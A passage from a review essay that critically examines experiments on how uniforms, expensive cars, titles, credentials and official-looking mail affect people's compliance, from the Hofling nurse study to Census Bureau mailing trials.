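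He wore each outfit on only one evening and stood at a different exit on the second, so the clothes are not the only possible cause. The researchers found the effect only in women. An earlier version by Lambert, in 1972, with a woman as the researcher, had found no overall effect, and dress influenced only older people. *Attire and charitable behavior* describes a tidier design, in which three female students each asked 60 others in their college hallways to give to a national charity, wearing "preppy" clothes half the time and messy ones the other half. More people gave when the collectors were well dressed.

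In both cases the clothes may have made the person's role more believable as well as indicating social standing. A scruffy man with a clipboard looks less like a market researcher, and a messy student with a canister looks less like someone who will pass the money on.

### Honking at an expensive car

In an experiment published in 1968, Anthony Doob and Alan Gross measured deference without making any request. They stopped either a new luxury car or an older car at a traffic light and kept it there after the light turned green, until 15 seconds had passed or the driver behind had honked twice. Kaswell (2017), in *Honking, Without and With a Rifle*, quotes their results for 82 drivers. Of those behind the older car, 47 per cent honked twice, compared with 19 per cent of those behind the luxury car.

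Doob and Gross advised caution about this contrast because far more people honked at least once at the old car. Among drivers who had honked once, 56 per cent honked again at the old car and 39 per cent at the luxury car, but the difference was not significant. Dividing one set of figures by the other shows that about 84 per cent honked at least once at the old car and about 49 per cent at the luxury car. If the groups were equal, the luxury car deterred about 35 per cent of drivers from honking, with an interval of roughly 16 to 54 per cent.

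People do not foresee their own deference to high-status cars. When PsyBlog's *The Honking Experiment* asked readers which car they would be more likely to honk at, 781 chose the high-status car and 532 the low-status one. Doob and Gross got a similar answer in 1968, and Bickman's students also failed to predict the effect of a uniform. If people predict their responses to status symbols this poorly, their later explanations of those responses deserve little more confidence.

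Later honking experiments have had mixed results, which Jann and Coutts (2017) review in *Social Status and Peer-Punishment*. Deaux (1971) found a similar but non-significant effect in the United States, while Chase and Mills (1973) found the opposite. Yazawa (2004) found the original effect in Japan, except when the expensive car displayed a learner's plate. That exception makes some sense if drivers use the car to judge who is driving, since the plate is better evidence.

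Jann and Coutts then ran two experiments in which they also recorded the blocked driver's car. In Bern in 1995 they held up 123 drivers with an Audi or an older Volkswagen Golf, and in Zurich in 2005 they held up 106 with a BMW or a Golf. The difference in status between the two cars mattered most. Each step of difference on a three-step scale raised the rate at which waiting drivers began to honk by about 40 per cent in Bern and 45 per cent in Zurich. Using a statistical model, they estimated that in Zurich about 20 per cent of drivers in high-status cars honked at the BMW within ten seconds, compared with more than 60 per cent of drivers in low-status cars.

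If an expensive car worked as an authority symbol, it would have reduced honking most among drivers of cheap cars. Jann and Coutts found only weak evidence that drivers treat high-status offenders more leniently in general, and they favour the explanation that people are more lenient toward those who seem to belong to their own group. The finding is open to doubt, because when they measured status by the price of the cars, the difference mattered about equally whichever car was more expensive. Still, it makes Doob and Gross's result an unreliable example of deference to wealth.

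### Copying, holding back and obeying

Different symbols may affect different kinds of behavior. A uniform may raise obedience to orders, while a suit may suggest that the wearer is competent and has something to lose, which makes him a useful person to copy. A pedestrian who sees a man in a suit step into the road may reason that the crossing is safe or that no police are nearby. In French and Raven's terms, the man's influence is informational, or perhaps referent, meaning that the pedestrian wants to resemble him. Good clothes may also make a polite request seem honest without making an order any more binding.

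This fits most of the results. Business clothes did not measurably increase obedience to a blunt order in either of Bushman's experiments, while smart dress made people more likely to follow a jaywalker, agree to a survey and give to a charity collection. Smart dress also raised compliance with the survey by about 20 points, which is outside the range of −13 to 14 points consistent with Bushman's two experiments on business dress.

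None of these experiments, however, compared a suit with a uniform across all three kinds of behavior in the same place. The experiments in which a suit worked differ from Bushman's in decade, country, burden on the subject and quality of design, and any of these differences could explain the contrast. Drivers' restraint fits the scheme worst, because their response depended so much on what they drove themselves. The best-supported part of the scheme is that a suit does not substitute for a uniform when a stranger gives an order in the street.

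### Uniforms that back up a rule

In Bickman's and Bushman's experiments, the person in uniform made up the demand, but people in uniform more often enforce an existing rule. Sigelman and Sigelman (1976), in *Authority and Conformity*, observed 726 drivers at four intersections in Lubbock, Texas, where signs prohibited right turns on a red light. Fewer drivers turned illegally when a person in uniform stood at the corner. Johnson, in *The psychological influence of the police uniform*, describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that the uniform was not that of any police force in the area and had no badge or weapons.

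The uniformed person at the corner gave no order, so drivers were complying with the law and only indirectly with that person. Fear of a fine explains this behaviour much better than it explains Bickman's results, since drivers knew that turning was an offence and that police officers could punish it. Violations may also have dropped because drivers who had overlooked the sign looked more carefully once they noticed someone official.

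The uniform's effect disappeared when the driver ahead, who was working for the researchers, made the illegal turn first. Sigelman and Sigelman report that this bad example had more influence with the uniform present than without it. The second result largely follows from the first, because if violations rise to a similar level in both cases, they must rise further where the uniform had reduced them. Still, the drop in deterrence is what one would expect if drivers took the uniform as a sign of a likely penalty, since they had just watched someone break the law in front of a person in uniform and drive off.

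In *To Violate or Not to Violate*, Farrar (1984) tested the same two influences on 2,219 pedestrians at a "Don't walk" signal. A uniformed figure again lowered violations, and a rule-breaking pedestrian raised them.

Sedikides and Jackson (1990), in *Social impact theory*, tested an instruction that a zookeeper would give as part of the job. At a zoo, an experimenter in a keeper's uniform or casual clothes asked 153 adults and 55 children, either firmly or mildly, not to lean on the railing of an exhibit. The researchers recorded what visitors did before the instruction, just after it, once the experimenter had left and in the next room. Visitors complied more with "high-strength" sources. Simply Psychology's *Social Impact Theory In Psychology* attributes the difference to the clothes, but "high-strength" may also refer to the firm manner, so the uniform's own effect is unclear.

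Compliance was also higher while the experimenter was close by. According to Simply Psychology, more visitors ignored the instruction as time went on, and larger groups disobeyed more. Bickman had found that a guard was no less effective after walking away, but the pedestrians in his study only had to hand over one coin. Keeping off a railing takes continued restraint, so an impostor who wants that kind of compliance may have to stay. Sedikides and Jackson did not find that the effect of the experimenter's authority depended on how close he was, so their results give no reason to think that the keeper's uniform in particular stopped working once he had gone.

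### Experimenters in smart clothes

Two studies of students who had agreed to take part in research found no benefit from formal dress. In Damon's *Dressed to Influence*, 68 participants watched a video in which a 22-year-old woman gave five directions, such as to use a blue pen and to turn the paper over at the end. Participants followed an average of 2.17 directions when she wore casual clothes and 1.06 when she wore professional clothes. Damon suggests that formal dress made people anxious or rebellious, or that students related more easily to someone dressed like themselves.

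There is reason to doubt that the clothes reversed the usual effect. In a separate check, students rated the professional outfit 2.73, below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (casual) to 5 (professional). Nobody in the professional group turned the paper over or left it on the desk, while 34 per cent of the casual group did each. Those two directions account for 0.68 of the total gap of 1.11 between the groups. Participants had to go to an experimenter afterwards to collect their course credit, so a small difference in how sessions ended could have led the professional group to carry their papers with them and produced much of the result.

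For *The Impacts of Researcher Attire on Participant Performance*, Basi (2022) showed 49 people a video of a researcher in casual clothes, formal wear or a white lab coat, who asked them to give maximum effort to some tracing tasks. The last task was impossible. The researcher's clothes made no significant difference to how long people kept trying. However, with about 16 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect. Basi also doubts that persistence was a good measure of obedience.

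In both experiments, the woman on the screen had a university's authority whatever she wore, because participants knew she was running a study. A pedestrian has only the clothes to judge by. An authority symbol may add less when people already accept the person's position.

### Could any striking costume do it?

A firefighter giving orders about parking is an odd sight, and oddness alone might make people pay attention and help. The best evidence for this alternative explanation comes from a Milan metro experiment reported in *Unexpected events and prosocial behavior* (Pagnini, Grosso and colleagues, 2025). A woman wearing a false pregnant belly boarded crowded carriages. On some rides, another experimenter, dressed as Batman, boarded through a different door about three metres away and did not interact with her. Passengers offered her a seat on 41 of 61 rides with Batman (67 per cent) and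 29 of 77 without him (38 per cent).

The difference is about 30 points (interval 14 to 46), as large as the effect of Bushman's uniforms. The allocation was not random, but two teams worked at the same time in separate cars of the train, so differences between rush hour and quiet periods did not bias the comparison.

Pagnini and colleagues think the unexpected sight broke people's routine and made them more aware of their surroundings. They concede that a superhero might instead have made passengers think of chivalry. Of the 32 helpers interviewed on Batman rides, 14 said they had not seen him, and none gave him as a reason for helping. The researchers suggest that attention may have spread from passenger to passenger. If Batman did cause the extra offers, the helpers did not identify the cause of their own behavior, and the same could be true of the people Bushman interviewed.

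Novelty explains some of the uniform results better than others. It could account for the effect of the unfamiliar uniform of 1988, which was meant to be noticeable, and for drivers at a red light suddenly remembering the rule. It is a poor explanation for the results with Bickman's milkman, who was at least as strange a sight as the guard when he gave orders but got much less compliance. Closer attention also might not help a requester whose story is suspicious, since an alert pedestrian might notice that the order makes no sense. The woman in Milan, however, asked for nothing and had an evident need, so closer attention would have given people no reason for suspicion.

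A direct test would have the same person give the same order dressed as a guard, as a civilian and in a conspicuous costume that carries no authority, such as a clown's. If people obeyed the clown as often as the guard, authority would explain little of their obedience.

### The state of replication

Researchers seem to have published few, if any, direct replications of the street experiments with uniforms since 2015. Recent work has examined obedience in other forms, including the Milgram replication with a female authority. Grzyb, Dolinski and colleagues (2025) also tried to repeat an earlier obedience study in *Doubting the power of prestige*.

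Research on how clothes affect the wearer has had more scrutiny than research on how they affect observers. A widely cited 2012 paper reported that wearing a lab coat sharpens attention. Burns, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *An Old Task in New Clothes*, repeated one of its experiments in a preregistered study and found no such effect, although their test could detect differences of seven milliseconds. This makes it a little less likely that a uniform changes a confederate's behavior enough to explain the street results, but a reaction-time test is weak evidence of how firmly a man speaks when dressed as a guard.

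The evidence that a uniform makes strangers obey an arbitrary order thus still rests mainly on Bickman's and Bushman's four experiments. All four took place in the United States more than 35 years ago, with about 500 pedestrians in total. Damon suggests that dress may have lost some of its influence as offices and universities have become more casual, but nobody has tested this by repeating the parking-meter experiments, in which pedestrians were told to give a stranger a dime or a nickel.

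## Titles and credentials tested in hospitals, offices and universities

An impostor can claim a title by telephone or in an email signature, but has to appear in person to use a uniform. In the best-known test of a claimed title, set in a hospital, nearly every nurse began to carry out a dangerous order from a "doctor" none of them had met. Later experiments made identical requests with and without a title or a show of authority, and found little or no difference in compliance. The contrast is partly due to method, because the hospital study had no untitled caller for comparison.

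### Dr Smith's telephone call

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and four colleagues published a field study of 22 nurses on night duty, which Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes. A man telephoned each nurse, introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department and asked the nurse to check the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, but the caller then ordered 20 mg for a patient called Mr Jones. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

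The researchers had invented Astroten, and the pills were sugar. A hidden observer stopped any nurse who approached the patient with the medication. The observer also ended the trial if the nurse began to contact another professional or if ten minutes passed. Of the 22 nurses, 21 (95 per cent) set out to give the drug. Only one asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

The nurses had four grounds for refusing, and they needed no special knowledge of drugs to recognize them. Hospital rules did not allow them to give medication on a telephoned instruction, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. The dose was twice the maximum on the label, and none of the nurses knew the caller or could confirm that he was a doctor.

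At another hospital, 21 student nurses and 12 graduate nurses read a description of the situation and wrote down what they would do. All the students and 10 of the graduates (83 per cent) said they would refuse the order. The graduates are the better comparison with the telephoned nurses, 95 per cent of whom began to carry it out.

The questionnaire group worked in different places from the telephoned nurses, and most were still in training. They also had no impatient doctor on the line, and a questionnaire encourages answers that look professional. Still, their predictions erred in the same direction as those of Bickman's students, who expected a guard's uniform to make little difference. People may keep such expectations even after learning how others behaved. Simply Psychology reports that Mazzocco and colleagues (2025) asked 414 adults to predict how they would behave in Milgram's experiment.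 Telling half of them how many of the original volunteers had gone to the highest shock did not significantly change their predictions.

### How much was due to the title

Hofling's study gives the compliance rate for one caller with one title. Without a control condition, it cannot show how much compliance the title added.

The obvious control would be a caller who gives the same order without claiming to be a doctor. Nearly every nurse would presumably refuse, so the title would add about 90 percentage points to compliance. But that difference would mostly show that nurses know who is allowed to prescribe drugs. A civilian can tell a pedestrian to pick up a bag, even if fewer people obey him than obey a guard, but a caller to a ward needs the doctor's title for the request to be a medical order at all.

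A more informative control would test a routine order from a doctor. If 22 of 22 nurses had given a permitted dose of a listed drug on the orders of a doctor they knew, the warning signs in Dr Smith's call would have barely reduced compliance. If only 15 had done so, because of busy wards or badly timed calls, the 95 per cent compliance with Dr Smith would be even more surprising. Comparing orders from consultants and junior doctors would show whether rank matters when both can prescribe.

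Interviews held within about half an hour of each call suggest that the false title gave the caller some coercive power as well as legitimacy, because a real doctor could make a nurse's working life unpleasant. The nurses said that doctors often prescribed by telephone, against regulations, and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. Dr Smith had also said that he was on his way, so a nurse who ignored him could expect to face him within minutes, whereas Bickman's guard had already turned the corner.

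This may help explain why nurses obeyed Dr Smith's telephone orders far more often than Milgram's volunteers obeyed the experimenter's. The volunteers would never have to work with the experimenter again.

About half of the 21 nurses who complied said they hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed, but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. If both groups were telling the truth, only about half of the 22 nurses knowingly went along with an overdose, far fewer than the usual summary of the study implies. But the nurses had just learned that they had failed a test, and some may have preferred to admit to carelessness than to say they had noticed the dose and gone along with it.

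The two answers also point to different explanations. Nurses who saw the dose and trusted the doctor made a judgment, even if a bad one, to rely on his expertise. Nurses who never took in the label fit Cialdini's shortcut account better, since a title and a routine task may have been enough to stop them from checking the dose. But nurses on night duty can also misread a label because they are tired, and the study could not distinguish this from deference.

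### Eighteen nurses and a familiar drug

Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson (1977) changed the situation in several ways to bring it closer to ordinary hospital practice. They telephoned 18 nurses with another overdose order, and only 2 prepared to carry it out.

| | Hofling and colleagues (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's name | "Dr Smith", unknown to the nurses | A real doctor whose name the nurses knew |
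| Drug | Astroten, which the nurses had never seen | Valium |
| Colleagues | Trial ended if the nurse began to contact another professional | Nurses could consult colleagues freely |
| Began to comply | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

The difference is 84 percentage points, with an interval of about 57 to 93 by Newcombe's method, which is too large to be due to chance. But each change could have contributed to it, and so could any shift in American nursing between the two studies.

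The nurses' familiarity with the drug may well explain the result. A nurse who has given Valium many times knows roughly what a normal dose looks like and what too much of it does, so an excessive order stands out at once, even without a careful reading of the label. About half of Hofling's compliant nurses said that they had missed the dose on the label. Knowing the drug also gives a nurse a specific reason to offer the doctor when refusing. The nurses of 1977 may therefore have been more likely to notice that something was wrong, and not necessarily braver.

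The doctor's name is the least likely cause, because a name the nurses recognised should have made the caller more believable. It could have made the caller less believable if they knew that this doctor was careful with sedatives, or if the voice sounded wrong. Either way, a title attached to a real and familiar name was not enough to persuade most of the nurses in this study to give an overdose.

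A lesson by JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, attributes the lower compliance to the chance to discuss decisions with others. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot support it, since a nurse who knew Valium well could have refused without speaking to anyone. Hofling's study also cannot show what a colleague would have said, because the observer stopped the trial as soon as a nurse sought one out. To separate the effects of consultation and familiarity with the drug, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by telling nurses working alone to give an overdose of Valium.

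More recent simulations produced rates between these extremes. Simply Psychology describes an experiment by Delaloye and colleagues (2020) in which 48 hospital teams practised resuscitating a child. A confederate playing a senior physician ordered the wrong heart drug, and 24 teams followed the order (interval 36 to 64 per cent). In another experiment, by Violato and colleagues (2022), 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students watched an actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to put a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight students challenged him directly and 21 did not.

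Both experiments used a senior doctor every time, so, like Hofling's, they cannot separate the effect of the doctor's status from other reasons for obeying. A team might also follow a wrong order from a junior doctor because nobody remembers the right drug. The experiments do show that neither 95 nor 11 per cent is the natural rate at which medical staff obey a doctor who is wrong.

### Emails with and without a title

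Titles can be tested more cleanly in universities, because a researcher can send hundreds of identical emails and change only the signature. Krawczyk and Reuben (2012), in *(Un)Available upon Request*, emailed 200 researchers who had promised in recent economics articles to supply extra material "upon request". The emails came from a researcher at either Columbia University or the University of Warsaw. Half gave the sender's position as assistant professor, and half gave no position.

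Of the 200 authors, 64 per cent replied and 44 per cent delivered the material. The sender's position and university affected the rates and the speed only "very weakly". Krawczyk and Smyk (2015), in *Gender, beauty and support networks in academia*, call the same differences "slight". With about 100 emails in each version, a difference in delivery needed to be about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. An effect as large as Bushman's firefighter had is therefore very unlikely, but the experiment could have missed an effect of five or ten points.

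There are good reasons to expect a weak effect here. The economists had already promised in print to help anyone who asked, so the request relied on that promise rather than the sender's standing. An assistant professor also has no right to give orders to other academics, and an email from someone at a university suggests a serious purpose even without a title. Krawczyk and Reuben did find that economists supplied material from published articles far more often than material from working papers.

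Krawczyk and Smyk then tested senders of even lower rank. Two master's students in Warsaw, a woman and a man, asked 205 experimental economists for the raw data behind their papers. About 75 per cent replied to each student, and 34 to 35 per cent sent data. The students got replies more often than the researchers in the earlier experiment but received what they asked for less often. The comparison is rough because the students sent a reminder after two weeks and asked for something more valuable. Still, such a high reply rate would be surprising if academics paid much attention to rank.

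The effort a favour required seems to have mattered more than who asked for it. In a further experiment with fictitious students, about 55 per cent of 1,287 academics sent a copy of a recent article, while about 30 per cent of 1,488 were willing to meet or talk about a possible doctorate. In each group, the senders varied in sex and attractiveness, but the rates at which academics agreed differed by no more than 11 percentage points between senders.

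### Asking for the office key

In *Physical location of smart key activators*, Bullee, Montoya and colleagues (2018) tested a request that was riskier to grant than an email for supplementary material. They sent 27 students (average age 21) to the offices of 116 academic staff at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Each student claimed to work for Facility Management, the department that runs the buildings, and said there had been complaints about the electronic door locks.

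The student first asked to test the key with a measuring box, admitting that he or she didn't know exactly what the box measured. The student then said that the test had reset the key, which now needed reactivating downstairs, and offered to take it there. Of the 116 employees, 68 (59 per cent, interval 50 to 68) let a stranger take away their office key. None of them went along or tried the lock to check whether the key still worked.

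People generally do not expect this of themselves. *Psychological manipulation*, an article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports a survey in which only 3 per cent of academic researchers in the Netherlands thought they would hand their office key to a stranger.

Every visitor used the department's name, so there is no way to tell how much it contributed to the 59 per cent. The reasons employees gave suggest that much of the effect came from the story. Some said that it seemed legitimate, some that they wanted to help solve the problem, and some that the locks were known to be difficult. The two steps may also have helped, because by the time the student offered to go downstairs, the employee had already handed over the key once and had a reason to want it fixed. Those who refused said such things as "I don't know you" or that they could reactivate the key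 themselves.

An earlier experiment by the same group did vary authority. In it, 31 "offenders" visited 118 employees and asked for their keys, and half of the offenders used authority to persuade them. Using authority made no significant difference to how many employees complied.

With about 59 employees on each side, the test would probably have detected an effect as large as the 29 points that Bushman's uniforms added, but it could easily have missed one of 10 points. Differences between the visitors make the test even less precise. In the 2018 study, individual students' success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, although some made only one visit. Students who made more visits succeeded more often, which Bullee and colleagues attributed to practice. If manner matters that much, an experiment has to spread its confident visitors evenly between the two conditions to detect a modest effect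 of authority.

The null result is nevertheless the best available evidence on whether a show of authority adds anything to a plausible story in an office, and it suggests that the story may be enough. An employee who hears about faulty locks and a helpful manufacturer already has a reason to comply, whereas a pedestrian ordered to give a motorist a dime is told almost nothing to explain the order, so the uniform has to supply the reason.

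### Diplomas on the wall

Cialdini gives a much more favourable example of the influence of credentials in W. P. Carey School's *The gentle science of persuasion, part five*. Physical therapists at a hospital complained to him that many stroke patients stopped exercising once they went home. Patients told him they knew their doctors' qualifications but not their therapists'. On his advice, the therapists put their degrees, awards and certificates on the walls of the therapy rooms, and "patient compliance jumped 34 percent".

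The article presents this as a study by Cialdini and colleagues, but it cites no publication and does not give the number of patients or describe a comparison group. It also does not say whether the 34 per cent is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If half of the patients had kept up their exercises before, the first would bring the figure to 67 per cent and the second to 84 per cent. It is unclear how anyone measured exercise in the patients' homes, and patients do not always tell therapists the truth about doing their exercises.

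Even an accurate before-and-after figure would be hard to interpret. Someone had just interviewed the patients about why they didn't exercise, which may have prompted some of them to start. The staff, worried about the problem, may also have begun to explain the exercises better. A sound test would put up the diplomas in randomly chosen therapy rooms and compare patients treated in rooms with and without them over the same months.

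The therapists' credentials were also genuine. If the diplomas worked, they did so because patients learned something true and relevant from them about the people giving advice, unlike a chatbot's false claim to hold a medical licence. The patients' compliance would then rest on expert power, and following the advice was in their own interest. However, an impostor could display the same diplomas, and few patients would check with the university.

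A popular finding about professors is even weaker evidence. Students who heard a visitor introduced as a professor judged him to be taller than did students who heard him introduced with a humbler title. This suggests that a title can affect what people perceive, and perhaps that they associate rank with size. But nobody asked the students to do anything, so the finding does not show whether a title makes people more likely to obey.

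### What made people less deferential

Of the factors that might reduce compliance, knowledge has the best support, though the evidence covers both knowledge of the task and knowledge of the trick. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew the drug. In the earlier experiment on handing over keys, the researchers told a random half of the employees how such tricks work, and 37 per cent of them handed over their keys, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others. The difference was about 25 percentage points (interval roughly 8 to 43), and the random assignment means that the warning very probably caused it. CREST adds that the benefit disappeared when more time passed between the warning and the visit.

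Knowledge of a subject may last longer than the effect of a warning. A nurse uses what she knows about Valium every week, but an employee who has read a leaflet about impostors may not meet one for years.

Consulting colleagues is a plausible protection, but the evidence for it is weaker. It comes mainly from the Valium study, whose result could be due to the change of drug. *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* reports from interviews that nurses usually double-checked doctors' orders, often in pairs, because they feared legal trouble if something went wrong. On busy wards, they sometimes skipped the check and followed routine. Dr Smith would have exploited this weakness by being in a desperate hurry.

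Yet pressure does not always make people more compliant. In the simulation with the failing anaesthetist, students with a higher mental workload challenged him more often, which Violato and colleagues had not expected. Having other people in the room is not enough to prevent compliance either. All the staff in the resuscitation experiment worked in teams, and half of the teams still followed the wrong order. Teams whose members challenged one another poorly were more likely to follow it, which suggests that a colleague helps mainly by being willing to object.

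A sense of responsibility may matter too. For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses about the last time they had received an order they thought might harm a patient. According to JoVE, nurses who had refused felt more personally responsible than those who had obeyed. This difference could have arisen afterwards, because a nurse who has carried out a harmful order has a reason to remember it as the doctor's decision. Dr Smith had offered his nurses the same excuse in advance by promising to sign the form.

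The way an authority gives an instruction also seems to affect whether people obey. In the resuscitation experiment, teams followed the wrong order more often when the senior physician behaved more hierarchically. This is only an association, since the researchers did not control the manner of the actor playing the physician, and he may have become more domineering with teams that were already yielding. The beetle experiment provides stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the wording, and far fewer people complied after being reminded that the choice was theirs.

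Politeness alone offers less protection than that result might suggest. The students at Twente ended their script by asking whether it was "OK with you" if they took the key downstairs. Employees could decline, but the question also presented taking the key as a favour, and most employees accepted.

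## Official-looking letters, messages and calls: mailing trials and simulated scams

People who receive a letter can't see or hear its sender, so any authority it has must come from the mailing itself. Dillman (2014), in *Review of Proposed Materials for Improving response rates and Survey awareness*, looked for signs of authority in the US Census Bureau's mail. A letter with no date, signature or named sender struck him as obviously unimportant. He thought a government return address and a notice of the penalty for private use made an envelope look official. He also wanted the envelope to carry the Census Bureau's name instead of "American Community Survey", because people accept that the Bureau may require an answer.

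Other common signs are seals, reference numbers, legal wording and deadlines, all of which an impostor can print. A seal identifies an institution and so implies legitimate power. Legal wording states that readers have a duty and suggests that someone may enforce it, which implies coercive power as well. A reference number suggests that someone keeps a file and will notice a missing reply. A deadline discourages people from putting the letter aside, and perhaps from checking whether it is genuine.

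Mail also takes the confederate's manner out of the experiment, but its biggest advantage over street experiments is the number of people. Researchers can send thousands of them the same letter with one line changed. If about half of them comply, a trial with n people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of roughly

2.8 × √(2 × 0.25/n)

That is 28 percentage points with 50 people in each group, as in Bushman's experiments, and 1.3 points with 24,000, the usual number in the Census Bureau's recent trials.

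The disadvantage of mailing trials is that researchers usually see only whether a reply came back. Dillman describes a study of people who failed to return the 1990 census form. Some didn't remember receiving it, and some never opened it. Others opened it but didn't start filling it in, started but didn't finish, or finished and did nothing more. A few sealed the completed form in its return envelope but never posted it. An authority symbol could affect any of these steps.

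### A memo that asked only for its own return

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports both the photocopier experiment and a test of whether office workers would obey a pointless memo. The researchers first collected 83 memos from the wastepaper baskets of 20 secretaries at the City University of New York's Graduate Center. They found that 68 per cent of the memos were polite, unsigned requests.

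They then sent 40 secretaries a sheet of paper through the internal mail. Its only message was that the secretary should return it immediately to Room 238, which did not exist. The message was worded as either a request or a demand, and the sheet ended with either a man's name or a reference number. Each of the four versions went to 10 secretaries.

Nine of the 10 secretaries who got the familiar version, a polite request with a number in place of a name, sent it back. The other three versions had return rates of 50, 60 and 70 per cent, or 18 of 30 secretaries in all. Langer and colleagues report the 30-point difference as statistically significant, but it is significant only on a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility of a difference in the opposite direction. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 50 points, so the familiar form may have made no difference.

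If the effect is real, it came from paperwork that looked ordinary. The demand sounded more authoritative than the request but did no better. The reference number did not secure compliance by itself, since at most 70 per cent of secretaries returned the demand that carried it. An impostor who wants a routine response may therefore do better by copying an organisation's everyday paperwork than by sounding commanding.

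Perhaps the more surprising result is that 27 of the 40 secretaries returned the sheet at all. But every copy came through the internal mail, so the experiment cannot show how much that affected the response. Returning a sheet takes a few seconds, and a secretary who noticed that it made no sense could still have found it easier to send back than to ask about. Langer and colleagues concede that their subjects may have been thinking about something other than the message.

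An earlier experiment in the same article gave less consistent results. The researchers posted five trivial questions to physicians and to people picked from the Manhattan telephone directory, with a covering letter that had no letterhead. Eleven of 20 physicians answered when the letter had what the researchers considered a normal form, and 6 of 19 when it did not. The other residents answered the normal form less often (4 of 20) than the unusual one (7 of 19). Langer and colleagues suggested afterwards that these residents were used to a different kind of letter, and for that reason the researchers checked the wastepaper baskets before the memo experiment. Altogether, 28 of 78 people (36 per cent) returned a meaningless questionnaire from a sender with no visible authority.

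Effort seems to limit this kind of compliance. At the photocopier, an empty reason helped only when the favour was small. When the person asking had more pages to copy than the person at the machine, 24 per cent agreed whether given an empty reason or none, compared with 42 per cent given a real one. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, reports that the article has more than 1,500 citations and mentions a partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). Three of the four studies in Folkes's paper used photocopier requests. In the first study, with 82 people, compliance depended on the kind of reason the requester gave, so people were evidently listening to some extent.

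### "Your response is required by law"

The Census Bureau sends the American Community Survey to about 3.5 million addresses a year, with detailed questions about the household and its home. People are legally required to answer because the survey is part of the census. Answering takes considerable effort, and some Americans have complained that the questions are intrusive and the reminders of the law overbearing. In response, the Bureau tested the effect of softening the reminders.

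Barth, Zelenak and colleagues (2016), in *2015 Envelope Mandatory Messaging Test*, removed "Your response is required by law" from two envelopes without changing the contents. By the time telephone interviewers would have started calling, 37.1 per cent of the households sent these envelopes had responded, compared with 42.5 per cent of those sent the usual ones. The difference is 5.4 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.5 to 6.3 points by the simple formula, based on about 24,000 addresses in each group.

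Later that year, the Bureau changed the letters as well. Oliver, Risley and Roberts (2016), in *2015 Summer Mandatory Messaging Test*, compared five sets of materials, some in the existing design and some in a new one with different logos, bold type and boxes. Risley and Berkley (2020), in *2018 ACS Mail Materials Test*, kept the legal notice on the envelopes and varied how strongly the contents stressed it. The table compares versions with a similar design but stronger or weaker legal wording, and its last column gives the difference in percentage points.

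| Trial | How the weaker version differed | Responded, stronger wording | Responded, weaker wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barth and colleagues | No notice on two envelopes | 42.5% | 37.1% | 5.4 |
| Oliver and colleagues, existing look | Notice removed from envelopes and most letters, softened elsewhere | 47.2% | 33.7% | 13.5 |
| Same trial, new look | Notice removed from envelopes and postcards, softened in letters | 50.8% | 39.4% | 11.4 |
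| Same trial, new look | One mention left, in small print on the back of a letter | 50.8% | 34.6% | 16.2 |
| Risley and Berkley | Notice kept on envelopes, less prominent inside | 55.1% | 52.5% | 2.6 |

The stronger wording did better in every comparison, and even the smallest difference had an interval above zero (about 1.6 to 3.6 points). The size of the difference depended on how much of the wording the researchers removed. In the trial that used the existing design, the difference grew as more mail arrived, from 3.9 points before the first reminder to 13.5 points before the telephone calls.

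These effects are smaller than the 29 points that Bushman's uniforms added, but the mail trials measured a response that was much harder to get. They also tested a change in emphasis in mailings that were all clearly from the government. A closer parallel to a uniform trial would compare the government's questionnaire with the same questionnaire from a sender with no official standing.

The envelope seems to matter a lot. Removing two printed lines from the outside lowered the response rate by 5.4 percentage points, while toning down the contents and leaving the outside alone lowered it by about half as much. Another version in the 2018 trial removed the notice from the last three letters but kept it on the envelopes. Its response rate was 49.9 per cent, not clearly different from the 50.6 per cent for nearly standard materials, although its new design may have hidden a small drop. People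 may need to see the notice only once, or it may work mainly by getting them to open the envelope.

The notice that a response is required by law may work partly by attracting attention, but what it announces apparently matters too. In online tests of designs for the survey's mail, described in the *2014 ACS Evaluation Report*, nine in ten participants highlighted "required by law" in an official-looking letter, more than three times as many as highlighted any other words. But other prominent messages had much less effect on responses. *Effects of benefits appeals, mandatory appeals, and variations in statements of confidentiality*, published by Dillman and others in 1996, tested two kinds of message on 30,000 households. Announcing the legal duty raised the number of completed census forms, even when the announcement was only on the envelope, while a prominent message about the benefits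 of the census had no significant effect. In the 2018 trial, adding "Open Immediately" to the first envelope raised early responses by just 0.8 points.

### The legal duty and the announcement of it

Everyone in the 2015 and 2018 trials had the same legal duty to answer, so the differences in the table come from how the mailings displayed that duty. A duty that people overlook appears to have little effect. This is about as close as the field evidence comes to separating the effect of an authority symbol from the effect of the authority behind it.

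Congress also asked what would happen if households were no longer required to answer. In March and April 2003 the Bureau truthfully told a sample of households that the survey was voluntary. Griffin, Raglin and colleagues (2003), in *Meeting 21st Century Demographic Data Needs*, found that cooperation by mail was more than 20 percentage points lower than in the same months of 2002. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparison of the American Community Survey Voluntary Versus Mandatory Estimates* notes that this was not a randomised experiment, so other changes between the two years may have contributed.

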